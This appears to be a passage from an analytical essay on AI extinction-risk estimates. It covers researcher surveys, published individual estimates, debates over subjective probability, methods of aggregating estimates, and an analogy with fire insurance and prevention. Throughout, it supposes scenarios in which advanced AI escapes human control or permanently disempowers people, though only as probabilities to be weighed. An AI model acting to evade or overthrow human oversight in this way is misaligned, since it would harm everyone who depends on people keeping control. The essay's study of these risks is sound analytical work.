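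Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. Grace more or less agrees, calling the answers rough estimates. She thinks they are useful mainly because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey disproves that whether the median is 5 or 10 percent. It is harder to say how far such numbers should guide decisions.

### Asking what worries researchers most

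In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 replies by hand. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) classified only 3.4 percent of the replies as existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. The team thinks that asking researchers for probabilities of extinction, as AI Impacts does, hides the diversity of their views.

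In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls the result a corrective to media hype. But the two surveys hardly conflict, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts' participants ranked their concerns similarly. Of 11 scenarios for the next 30 years, false information came first, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern.

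The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the replies. The team counted existential risk separately from "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "safety" (1.6 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent). Together the four make up at most 10 percent of replies, about the same share as malicious use, though some replies may count under more than one heading. Merging misuse with related categories would also raise its share, to nearly a quarter of all replies.

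Each team has criticised the other's methods, and they disagree about the London survey's response rate, which O'Donovan and colleagues put at 7.6 percent and Grace at 4 percent. Both figures can be right, because the London team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6 percent) started the survey and 4,260 (4.3 percent) ended up in the final analysis. The higher figure is more comparable to AI Impacts' 15 percent, which counts everyone who answered at least one question. Even on that comparison, AI Impacts got responses from about twice as large a share of the people it contacted.

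The London survey found that extinction is not what most AI researchers think of first. Most are also fairly optimistic, with 87 percent saying that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes from AI that beats people at every task were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad one. In the plane analogy, the engineers presumably don't have this mixture of hope and alarm.

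### More recent surveys

Estimates can be far higher when respondents select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which adapted AI Impacts' question about extinction. Before the event, the median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys, but the main reason for the gap is probably that worried people go to events about AI risk. Grace's precautions against this kind of bias were worthwhile.

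The probabilities are higher when the threshold for a catastrophe is lower. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Quoting these figures as the odds of extinction would be a worse mistake than the one about "half".

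More than half of the participants in the newest survey of researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 researchers what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate and 38 percent a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the two surveys used different questions and participants. Researchers can also want to slow down because of job losses or cyberattacks, so their support for slowing down doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

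### Estimates from named researchers

Individual estimates have become much more public since Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. He wrote in his resignation post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that senior people at AI companies often soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. Several researchers then spoke up.

Evan Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, Axios reported. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gives extinction at least a 10 percent chance, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In October, Alex Turner, formerly of DeepMind, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according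 to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. He said the risk depends on what people do next and called for slowing the largest training runs.

Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" but gave no number (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

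Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is far more alarming than the 10 percent from the surveys because it covers only ten years, whereas the survey questions about extinction and control had no time limit. Spread evenly, his figure is over 1 percent a year. The survey median of 5 percent within a century is about 0.05 percent a year, or a twentieth of Hubinger's rate.

These estimates show that some people who have worked inside the leading companies are at least as pessimistic as the worried half of the survey. Their experience makes them closer to the engineers in the story than most of the survey's participants, who qualified by publishing a paper and may never have worked on the most advanced systems. The estimates don't show what the typical researcher thinks, because Hubinger, Nanda and Turner aren't a random sample, and researchers who put the risk at 0.1 percent seldom make the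 news.

### An accurate version of the sentence

The surveys do not show that half of AI researchers think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. Only a minority of those invited responded. The 10 percent median comes from only one wording of the question, and that wording produced an incoherent result in both years. The outcome also includes permanent disempowerment, and Grace warns that shortening it to "extinction" can mislead, since some participants mentioned other disasters in their comments.

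An accurate version would be "In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers who responded said there was at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment." To keep the 10 percent figure, a writer could say that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

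Even after this correction, the risk is far too high for an ordinary trip. Suppose only 38 percent of the engineers see at least a 10 percent chance of a crash, and the rest are certain the plane is safe. The average estimate is still at least 3.8 percent, which is 380 times the highest risk that a trip worth $1,000 would justify.

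## Accident statistics and personal estimates of probability

The 3.8 percent is an average of opinions, whereas Barnett and Reig Torra counted deaths and boardings on real flights to get their figure of one death per 13.7 million boardings. Both are probabilities, which makes them easy to compare, as the plane analogy does. Some critics think the opinions are so poorly supported that governments should ignore the numbers.

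### Counting and judging

An accident rate is estimated by dividing the number of failures by the number of attempts, and the number of failures also indicates how precise the estimate is. If airlines have 100 fatal crashes in a billion flights, the estimated rate is 1 in 10 million. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 10 (the square root of 100), so the error is about 10 percent. Four crashes in 40 million flights give the same estimate with an error of about 50 percent. Even after *n* attempts without a failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For superintelligence, *n* is zero, so the formula sets no upper limit on the failure rate.

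A personal estimate of probability can look invented because it doesn't require any repeated trials. Steven Pinker objected in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in a passage quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, that we cannot replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes. He concluded that a probability for a rare event in a complex system is little more than a report of someone's confidence.

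Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues that personal estimates of probability can be good or bad. Although we can't rerun a presidency to check a forecaster's 17 percent chance of impeachment, we can collect all the events to which the forecaster gave 17 percent and see whether about 17 percent of them happened. An oil trader would do better over the years with numbers that pass this test than with random ones. Alexander concludes that calling such numbers probabilities does no harm.

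The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. A champagne maker whose bottles burst at a steady rate faces only a risk, and can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory faces uncertainty, because there is no large group of similar decisions from which to calculate the chance of success. The chance of an AI catastrophe is uncertain in the same way. Knight thought that people still have to form judgements under uncertainty, and that profit comes from business people doing so and acting on them.

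### Which past cases count

Every accident frequency depends on a reference class, the set of past cases that someone treats as similar to the new one. A car insurer might use drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that the choice might change the insurer's estimate by a tolerable 20 percent. Choosing a class is harder for political events. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

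With AI, the choice of reference class can produce almost any estimate of the risk. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander imagines someone who counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and concludes that the risk is near zero. An opponent counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, and puts the risk near 100 percent. People who argue about AI call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

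Neither class gives much evidence about the risk, even if we accept it as relevant. A hundred harmless inventions only show, by the 3/*n* rule, that the risk per invention is probably below 3 percent, which doesn't exclude a 1 percent chance of extinction. The record would also show no extinctions whatever the risk, because nobody would survive to record one. The same problem undermines Shendruk's remark that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. The class of human species is weak because some earlier species may have evolved into their successors rather than been killed by them.

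Counting the deaths that AI has already caused would not help estimate the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects that a trend line through those deaths would give a very low probability, but it would describe today's systems rather than the ones people fear.

### No cases, no theory, no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most thorough case against using personal estimates of AI extinction risk in public policy. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by counting similar cases, calculating from a theory, or pointing to a record of good forecasts, and that none of these methods works for extinction from AI.

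A good theory lets astronomers estimate the risk of an asteroid impact that would end a civilisation, even though no one has seen one. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from their sizes to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Researchers have nothing comparable for AI. They have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how many computations a brain performs, but those estimates are shaky and don't address whether people would lose control.

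That leaves the forecaster's record as a way to check a personal estimate. Tetlock's method is to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. In *The problem with P(doom)* (slang for a person's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe), the economist Harford (2026) points out that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, observes that Alexander gives extinction a higher probability than a betting market gives Marco Rubio of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Both estimates are stated as probabilities, but the people betting on Rubio will find out whether they were right, and will lose money if they were wrong.

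A forecaster's good record on elections may also be poor evidence of how well they estimate the risk of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. Someone who puts a one-in-a-million danger at 1 percent, ten thousand times too high, could therefore have an excellent record.

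This result depends on the mix of questions. Only 1 in 100 concerns an event rare enough for the two forecasters to disagree. If every question instead concerned a one-in-a-million event, the forecaster who always says at least 1 percent would expect about three of the events to happen in 300 questions. If those forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5 percent. So testers can detect the exaggeration if they ask about enough rare events, but they still can't show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI.

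A project that began in September 2026 tries to narrow that gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which AI models forecast disasters caused by AI. Harford explains that these disasters range from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of the world's population, and that the smaller ones are common enough for the forecasts to be checked. The models estimate the chance of the largest at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. These forecasts deserve some attention because, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But he adds that researchers still need to learn how fast this success fades on less ordinary questions.

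Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on forecasters who assign zero probability to an event that then happens, so those who are unsure have a reason to err upwards. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and specialist forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The reasons they wrote down were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

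Shendruk's version, from September 2026, is shorter and angrier. She lists public estimates that range from "above zero" (Sam Altman) to over 95 percent (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky), and argues that people who accept one of them are trusting a reputation rather than a method. She adds that a new survey wouldn't help because "a fresher hunch is still just a hunch." In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Gold (2026) argues that researchers should explain publicly how things could go wrong without giving a probability, since listeners assume that an expert's percentage is based on data.

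Without a numerical estimate, listeners have to guess how likely a speaker thinks an event is. Alexander points out that "very unlikely" could describe both a trip to Pluto by 2050 and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy. A researcher who says only that AI "could" kill everyone might mean a probability of 50 percent or one in a billion.

### Doing nothing is also a bet

Grace answers this kind of criticism by arguing that policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government that rushes a technology and a government that regulates it are both acting on a guess about how large the harms and benefits will be. Similarly, a passenger who calls the risk of flying unknowable, but boards the plane for a trip worth $1,000, is acting just like someone who puts the risk below 1 in 10,000.

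Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants the restriction has to justify the probability estimate behind it. A person can accept this rule about who owes an explanation without having any view about the probability. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, which is itself a forecast. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can predict these things.

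People act on personal estimates of probability when the stakes are high. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama's advisers put the chance that he was in the compound at between about 40 and 95 percent, though they had no set of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. Doctors who suspect bacterial meningitis start antibiotics before laboratory tests confirm it. A civil court can award damages because it finds that a single event more likely than not happened, and a judge can halt a building project before trial because serious harm seems likely.

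These examples refute the idea that only frequencies can justify action, but they don't show that every personal estimate deserves the same trust. Intelligence analysts and doctors often learn whether they were right, and lawyers can challenge the evidence for a claim in court. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same number can justify different decisions, depending on how sound the evidence is and how widely reasonable people disagree. Estimates of AI risk rest on weak evidence, and reasonable people disagree widely about them.

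Hickman (2024), then working at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as economic effects. It is less clear whether someone who foresaw the pace of AI progress is also a good judge of extinction risk, but a record of forecasting AI progress is surely more relevant than a record of forecasting elections.

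### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Cowen (2023) treats uncertainty as a reason to go ahead. He writes that nobody foresaw what the printing press would bring when it was new, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also warns that destruction is easier to imagine than a complicated future in which society keeps functioning, so people who keep thinking about the subject tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

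Alexander uses the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it would do. He considers three ways to rescue the argument.

- Perhaps disasters that kill humanity have a low base rate (the frequency in past cases). But there is no base rate for starships or for superintelligence, only a choice of reference classes.
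- Perhaps extinction is just one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1 percent chance. But anyone can lengthen the list by inventing more outcomes, and they needn't be equally likely.
- Perhaps a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Doctors reasoned like this early in 2020, when they took the lack of studies on whether the new coronavirus spread between people as evidence that it didn't.

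Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't justify assuming safety, though his own rule for total ignorance is less convincing. He says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. But somebody equally ignorant about three outcomes (extinction, permanent loss of control, and neither) would presumably give each a third, so the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. He found the same flaw in the list of a hundred. He does say that nobody is totally ignorant about AI, and his own estimates are well below 50 percent. In 2023 he gave 33 percent with no deadline, and in 2024 he gave 20 percent by the year 2100.

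His reply also doesn't address Cowen's better argument. Cowen himself imagines readers asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. He answers that American dominance and the long absence of radical technological change are ending anyway: "So there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table." In terms of the boarding rule, Cowen is saying that *q*, the danger on the ground, is also unknown.

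This claim is about the alternatives, so the starship doesn't refute it. But a world can be unsettled without facing extinction, and Cowen gives no reason to think that waiting is as dangerous as going ahead. He is also selectively agnostic, since he expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad even though he says nobody can foresee such things. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen* noted that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

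Cowen and Alexander disagree more about restrictions than about research. Cowen supports work on making AI systems do what people want, and has funded some of it. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he complained that people worried about AI had not made a convincing case and were too ready to give the state more power.

### When half the engineers say 10 percent and half say 0.1

Suppose half the engineers put the chance of a crash at 10 percent and the other half put it at 0.1 percent. The plain average is 5.05 percent. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A 10 percent chance means odds of 9 to 1 against a crash, and a 0.1 percent chance means 999 to 1 against. The square root of 9 × 999 is about 95, and odds of 95 to 1 against mean a 1.04 percent chance, about a fifth of the plain average.

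| Estimate of the calmer half | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1 percent | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 1 in a million | 5.0% | 0.03% |
| Zero | 5.0% | Zero |

The plain average hardly changes when the less worried half lower their estimates, because the highest numbers dominate it. The geometric mean is too sensitive to low estimates, and a single engineer who says zero brings it to zero, however worried the others are. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents answered zero to one of the questions, so anyone using this method would first have to replace the zeros with some small number, and the result would depend heavily on the number chosen.

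The better method depends on why the engineers disagree. If one group is right and the passenger has no idea which, the plain average is correct, because the passenger has an even chance of facing a 10 percent risk or a 0.1 percent risk. If everyone is making a noisy guess at the same quantity, and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is closer to the truth. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the groups pool their estimates before or after taking into account a new fact that both have learned.

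In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates uses this kind of reasoning to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent. He argues that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by factors of ten or a hundred, and that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. In the comments on the forum version, he accepted that there is also a reasonable argument for simple means. A passenger has a strong argument for them, because learning that the plane is *probably* in good condition is little comfort if there is a substantial chance that it is one of the bad ones, where most of the deaths would occur.

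By either result, the risk is too high for an ordinary trip. But suppose the trip is worth $300,000 and there is no other plane. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the highest acceptable risk of death is 3 percent. The plain average is above that limit and the geometric mean is below it, so the passenger should board only if they use the geometric mean.

### Ellsberg's urns

Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, even when they have no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard demonstration in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. Most people choose the first urn when offered a prize for drawing red, and choose it again when offered the same prize for drawing black.

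No single credence can explain both choices. Someone who avoids the second urn whether betting on red or black should think that fewer than half its balls are red and that fewer than half are black, which can't both be true. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

Alexander would treat the urns alike. He gives 50 percent for heads on a fair coin, on a coin that may be biased either way, and on a mystery object with outcomes arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. In his view, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much a person knows. The economist Howard Raiffa argued for the same conclusion about Ellsberg's second urn. A player who tosses a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on has exactly a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever the mixture. This method doesn't work for AI, because extinction would be the losing outcome however the coin landed.

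One way to make ambiguity aversion precise is to give each option a range of probabilities and choose the option whose worst case is least bad. For the plane, this rule favours staying at home, because the risk of boarding might be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, whereas the risk of an afternoon at home is tiny and well known.

For AI, the rule doesn't always favour delay. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is between 0.1 and 10 percent if developers continue, and between 0.5 and 4 percent if they wait. The rule favours waiting, because its worst case is lower. But if waiting might let a more reckless developer take the lead, the top of its range could rise to 15 percent, and the rule would then favour continuing. Ambiguity aversion favours the option whose dangers people understand better, which is only sometimes the cautious one.

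Supporters of delay can argue that the risks of a world without superintelligence are better known. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, so by the 3/*n* rule the chance that natural causes will wipe out humanity is probably below 1 in 100,000 a year (though only survivors can do this calculation). But the record doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered viruses. In the AI-made forecasts that Harford reports, the chance that some disaster kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 is 8.5 percent, and AI accounts for less than 5 percentage points of that. Advanced AI might reduce the other dangers or make them worse.

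### What a rough number can support

Disagreement among the engineers is a reason to inspect the plane. A passenger who uses the plain average would turn down the $300,000 trip and gain nothing. If an inspection would show which half of the engineers is right, it gives that passenger a 50 percent chance of learning that the risk is only 0.1 percent. Flying would then be worth $290,000, after subtracting an expected loss of $10,000, so the inspection is worth up to $145,000. For the $1,000 trip it is worth nothing, because the passenger should refuse even at 0.1 percent.

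Grace draws much the same lesson from her surveys. She thinks their numbers should usually lead to urgent analysis rather than to action on the exact figures. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety because he did *not* know how worried to be and wanted more people to find out. He notes that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. Nobody knows whether mathematicians can achieve that, but little would be lost by letting some of them try.

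Closer study could improve these estimates by breaking them into parts. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that AI researchers have no special knowledge of whether an engineered virus could kill everyone, which is a question for other sciences. An answer would also help governments choose a precaution, which a single percentage can't do. Harford tells of a computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government could have a perfectly accurate P(doom) and still protect against the wrong thing.

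Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the danger is negligible. Supporters of a policy can check this by finding the lowest probability at which it is worth adopting, then seeing whether reasonable estimates fall on both sides of that number. If all the estimates are higher, the policy is justified whichever one is right. If a policy is worth adopting at 5 percent but not at 1 percent, the case for it may depend only on how someone averaged the same set of opinions.

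## Fire insurance and why households buy it

Fire insurance is the usual example of a precaution worth buying against something unlikely. Zeckhauser describes the bargain in *The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics*: the buyer pays a small premium and receives benefits if a rare and expensive event happens. A household with a 0.3 percent chance of a fire each year will probably go 30 years without one (the chance is about 91 percent), yet few people would say it had wasted its premiums. Applied to AI, the argument is:

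1. A prudent household pays for fire insurance although it doesn't expect a fire.
2. Spending on AI safety is like a premium, and an AI catastrophe is like a fire.
3. So society should spend something on AI safety even if it doesn't expect a catastrophe.

The argument is meant for people who think a catastrophe is unlikely, and it concludes only that they should support some spending. *You Don't Have to Be an AI Doomer to Support AI Safety* makes much the same case without mentioning insurance. Its author puts the chance that AI will doom humanity within 15 years at 2.76 percent, but thinks that people who would say 1 in 1,000 should support safety work too. He values humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion or more, about ten years of world output, so cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 trillion. On these figures, someone who puts the whole risk at 1 in 1,000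 should pay that much only for a programme that eliminates the risk.

The AI Impacts median of 5 percent within a century works out to about a sixth of the household's yearly risk of fire, and Hubinger's estimate works out to over three times the fire risk. Someone who insures a house could not ignore either estimate merely because the event is improbable.

### Why a household pays more than its expected loss

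Insurers have to pay staff and make a profit, so they charge more than they expect to pay out in claims, a difference economists call the loading. The average customer therefore loses money. Buying insurance can still be rational, because a dollar matters more to a household that has just lost its house than to one that hasn't.

Suppose a household has wealth of $500,000, including a $300,000 house, and fire has a 0.3 percent chance of destroying the house this year. The expected loss is $900. Suppose also that the household has logarithmic utility, a standard model of risk aversion in which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth. A fire would leave the household with $200,000, and an extra dollar would then be worth two and a half times as much to it as before.

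Without insurance, the household's expected utility is

0.997 × ln(500,000) + 0.003 × ln(200,000)

With full insurance at a premium *P*, its utility is ln(500,000 − *P*) whether or not the house burns. The highest premium worth paying makes the two equal:

*P* = 500,000 × (1 − 0.4^0.003) ≈ 1,373

A fire would leave the household with 40% of its wealth. If an insurer charges $1,200 a year, the household pays $300 a year more than it gets back on average, but it is still better off with the policy.

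How much more than $900 the household would pay depends on how much of its wealth is in the house:

| Total wealth | Highest premium for the $300,000 house | Excess over the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $928 | 3% |
| $500,000 | $1,373 | 53% |
| $310,000 | $3,177 | 253% |

A rich household gains little from insurance because the possible loss is small relative to its wealth. Small losses are hardly worth insuring for the same reason. A household with $500,000 would pay less than a cent above the expected loss of $3 to avoid a 0.3 percent chance of losing $1,000.

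The model fails when the loss would take everything. Logarithmic utility falls to minus infinity as wealth falls to zero, so a household that owned only the house would give up nearly all its wealth to avoid a 0.3 percent risk of losing it, which no one would do. The essay on AI safety has a similar problem, because its author calls extinction a "near-infinite loss" and treats the loss from excessive caution as finite. An infinite loss would justify any sacrifice that made it even slightly less likely.

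An insurer can afford to charge $1,200 because it has many customers whose houses catch fire independently of one another. With 10,000 customers it expects 30 fires a year, and the actual number typically differs from that by 5 or 6. With a million it expects 3,000 fires, give or take about 55, so its cost per customer hardly varies.

A household buys fire insurance because of the harm a fire would do to it, while pooling explains why an insurer is willing to sell the policy. Critics sometimes object that humanity can't spread its risk like this because it has only one future, but a household also has only one house.

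### What households leave uninsured

Mortgage lenders commonly require home insurance, which covers fire among other things, so its popularity is weak evidence that people are prudent. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) notes that owners without a mortgage can choose not to buy it. *A Premium Crisis* cites estimates that the share of homeowners without insurance rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 12 percent in 2023. A newer estimate, in Pro Builder's *More Than 12 Million Homeowners Are Uninsured*, is about 14 percent. Many of these people know the risk but can't easily afford the premium.

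Flood insurance is a better test of what people do when nobody makes them insure. About 4 percent of American homeowners have it, according to an official estimate reported by the Congressional Research Service (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that the rest are making a mistake, since many houses are unlikely to flood. The early history of the federal flood programme is better evidence. Kunreuther (2018) recounts in *Reauthorizing the National Flood Insurance Program* that the programme offered large discounts to existing homes in flood-prone areas, yet few owners bought policies in the first five years, and Congress made flood insurance compulsory for vulnerable properties in 1973. The rule now applies to owners in mapped floodplains who have a mortgage from a federally backed or regulated lender.

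Many people who buy flood insurance soon drop it. Of the 841,000 policies that the programme issued in 2001, 73 percent were still in force a year later, a third after four years and a fifth after eight, according to Kunreuther in Carrier Management (2013). Surely only some of the owners who dropped out in the first year had moved. Kunreuther and Pauly, in *Behavioral Economics of Multiperiod Insurance Purchasing Behavior*, write that people often consider insurance only after they have suffered a loss, then cancel after a few years without a claim.

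Ignorance of the odds may explain part of this. In *Insurance Decision-Making for Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2015) removed this factor by telling participants the odds. The participants, 1,834 adults in Florida, imagined owning a $100,000 house for ten rounds, with a 4 percent chance in each round that a hurricane would do $50,000 of damage. About three-quarters of them could choose whether to insure. The premium was $1,600, $2,000 or $2,400, depending on the group, and the expected loss was $2,000 per round.

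In the experiment, 63 percent of participants behaved consistently with expected utility theory. Many of the others went without insurance, suffered a loss, felt bad about it and then bought a policy, although they knew the odds had not changed. Insured participants who escaped damage rarely dropped their policies, unlike real flood insurance customers. Real customers have to find out the odds for themselves, and they pay with real money.

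Even households that buy flood insurance don't choose policies as expected utility theory predicts. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) examined the decisions of more than 100,000 households. They chose low deductibles (the part of a loss that the owner pays) and high limits on coverage, the opposite of what expected utility models predict. Models that allowed people to distort probabilities fitted their choices better.

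So real households often don't treat rare disasters as the prudent household in the first premise does. Their tendency to buy insurance after a loss is particularly discouraging for AI, since nobody can learn from human extinction and insure against it next time. People who want more AI safety spending could point out that Congress responded to the same weakness with a legal requirement. That argument supports making the decision collectively, and it relies on people's imprudence rather than their good sense.

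### Compensation and prevention

The main weakness of the analogy is that insurance compensates victims after a fire but doesn't prevent one. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. If people survived but permanently lost control of the future, money might still exist, but they could hardly count on being allowed to keep it.

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways of dealing with a possible loss. A household can buy market insurance, which pays compensation. It can spend money to make the loss smaller, for example by buying a fireproof safe. They called this self-insurance. Or it can make the loss less likely, for example by replacing old wiring. They called this self-protection, though the plainer word is prevention. Most AI safety research is an attempt at prevention, so it is more like replacing old wiring than buying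 fire insurance.

Courbage (2001) notes in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* that Ehrlich and Becker reached the surprising conclusion that market insurance may encourage prevention. If an insurer can inspect a home's wiring and sets its price accordingly, a household that halves its chance of fire cuts its expected claims from, say, $900 to $450 and gets a lower premium. If the insurer can't tell good wiring from bad, the insured household has less reason to improve it, a problem economists call moral hazard.

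People may want no insurance for something money can't replace, yet still pay a good deal to prevent its loss. *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) analyses such losses, with examples including family snapshots, a pet, good health and the life of a child. Compensation is useful to the extent that the loss makes each extra dollar more valuable. The death of a dependent child is terrible for parents but doesn't leave them short of money, so Cook and Graham infer that the parents' demand for insurance on the child's life would be negative.

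The household with $500,000 can illustrate one of their cases. Suppose losing its photograph albums would be as bad as losing a tenth of its wealth, however rich or poor it was. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is then worth as much without the albums as with them, so the household wouldn't insure them even if the premium were no more than the expected payout. But it would pay up to $50,000 to rescue them from certain destruction, and up to about $158 a year to remove a 0.3 percent yearly risk of losing them.

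Cook and Graham prove more generally that when something is irreplaceable and people value it more as they become richer, the amount of insurance a person would choose at a fair price is always less than the value that person should put on protecting it. So the lack of a market for extinction insurance doesn't show that people place little value on preventing extinction.

### Paying for prevention and losing anyway

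Risk-averse people pay more than the expected loss for insurance, but they don't necessarily pay extra for prevention. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984), a working paper that appeared in a journal the next year, proved that a more risk-averse person will spend more on making a loss smaller but may spend less on making it less likely.

Fire prevention can fail. If a household replaces its wiring and has a fire anyway, it loses both the house and the money it spent on the wiring, which is worse than any outcome it faced before. Partial prevention therefore makes the worst outcome less likely but more expensive, whereas full insurance removes it by covering the loss.

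The table shows how this affects the same household. A risk-neutral household would pay up to the amount in the middle column.

| Chance of fire, before and after | Reduction in expected loss | Most the risk-averse household would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% to 0.15% | $450 | $685 |
| 10% to 5% | $15,000 | $20,800 |
| 70% to 40% | $90,000 | $72,700 |

The household would pay more for prevention than the reduction in its expected loss when fire is unlikely, much as it would for insurance, but less when fire is likely. At a price of $80,000, a risk-neutral household would take the measure in the last row. The risk-averse household would refuse, because it would still have a 40 percent chance of a fire, which would now leave it with $120,000 instead of $200,000.

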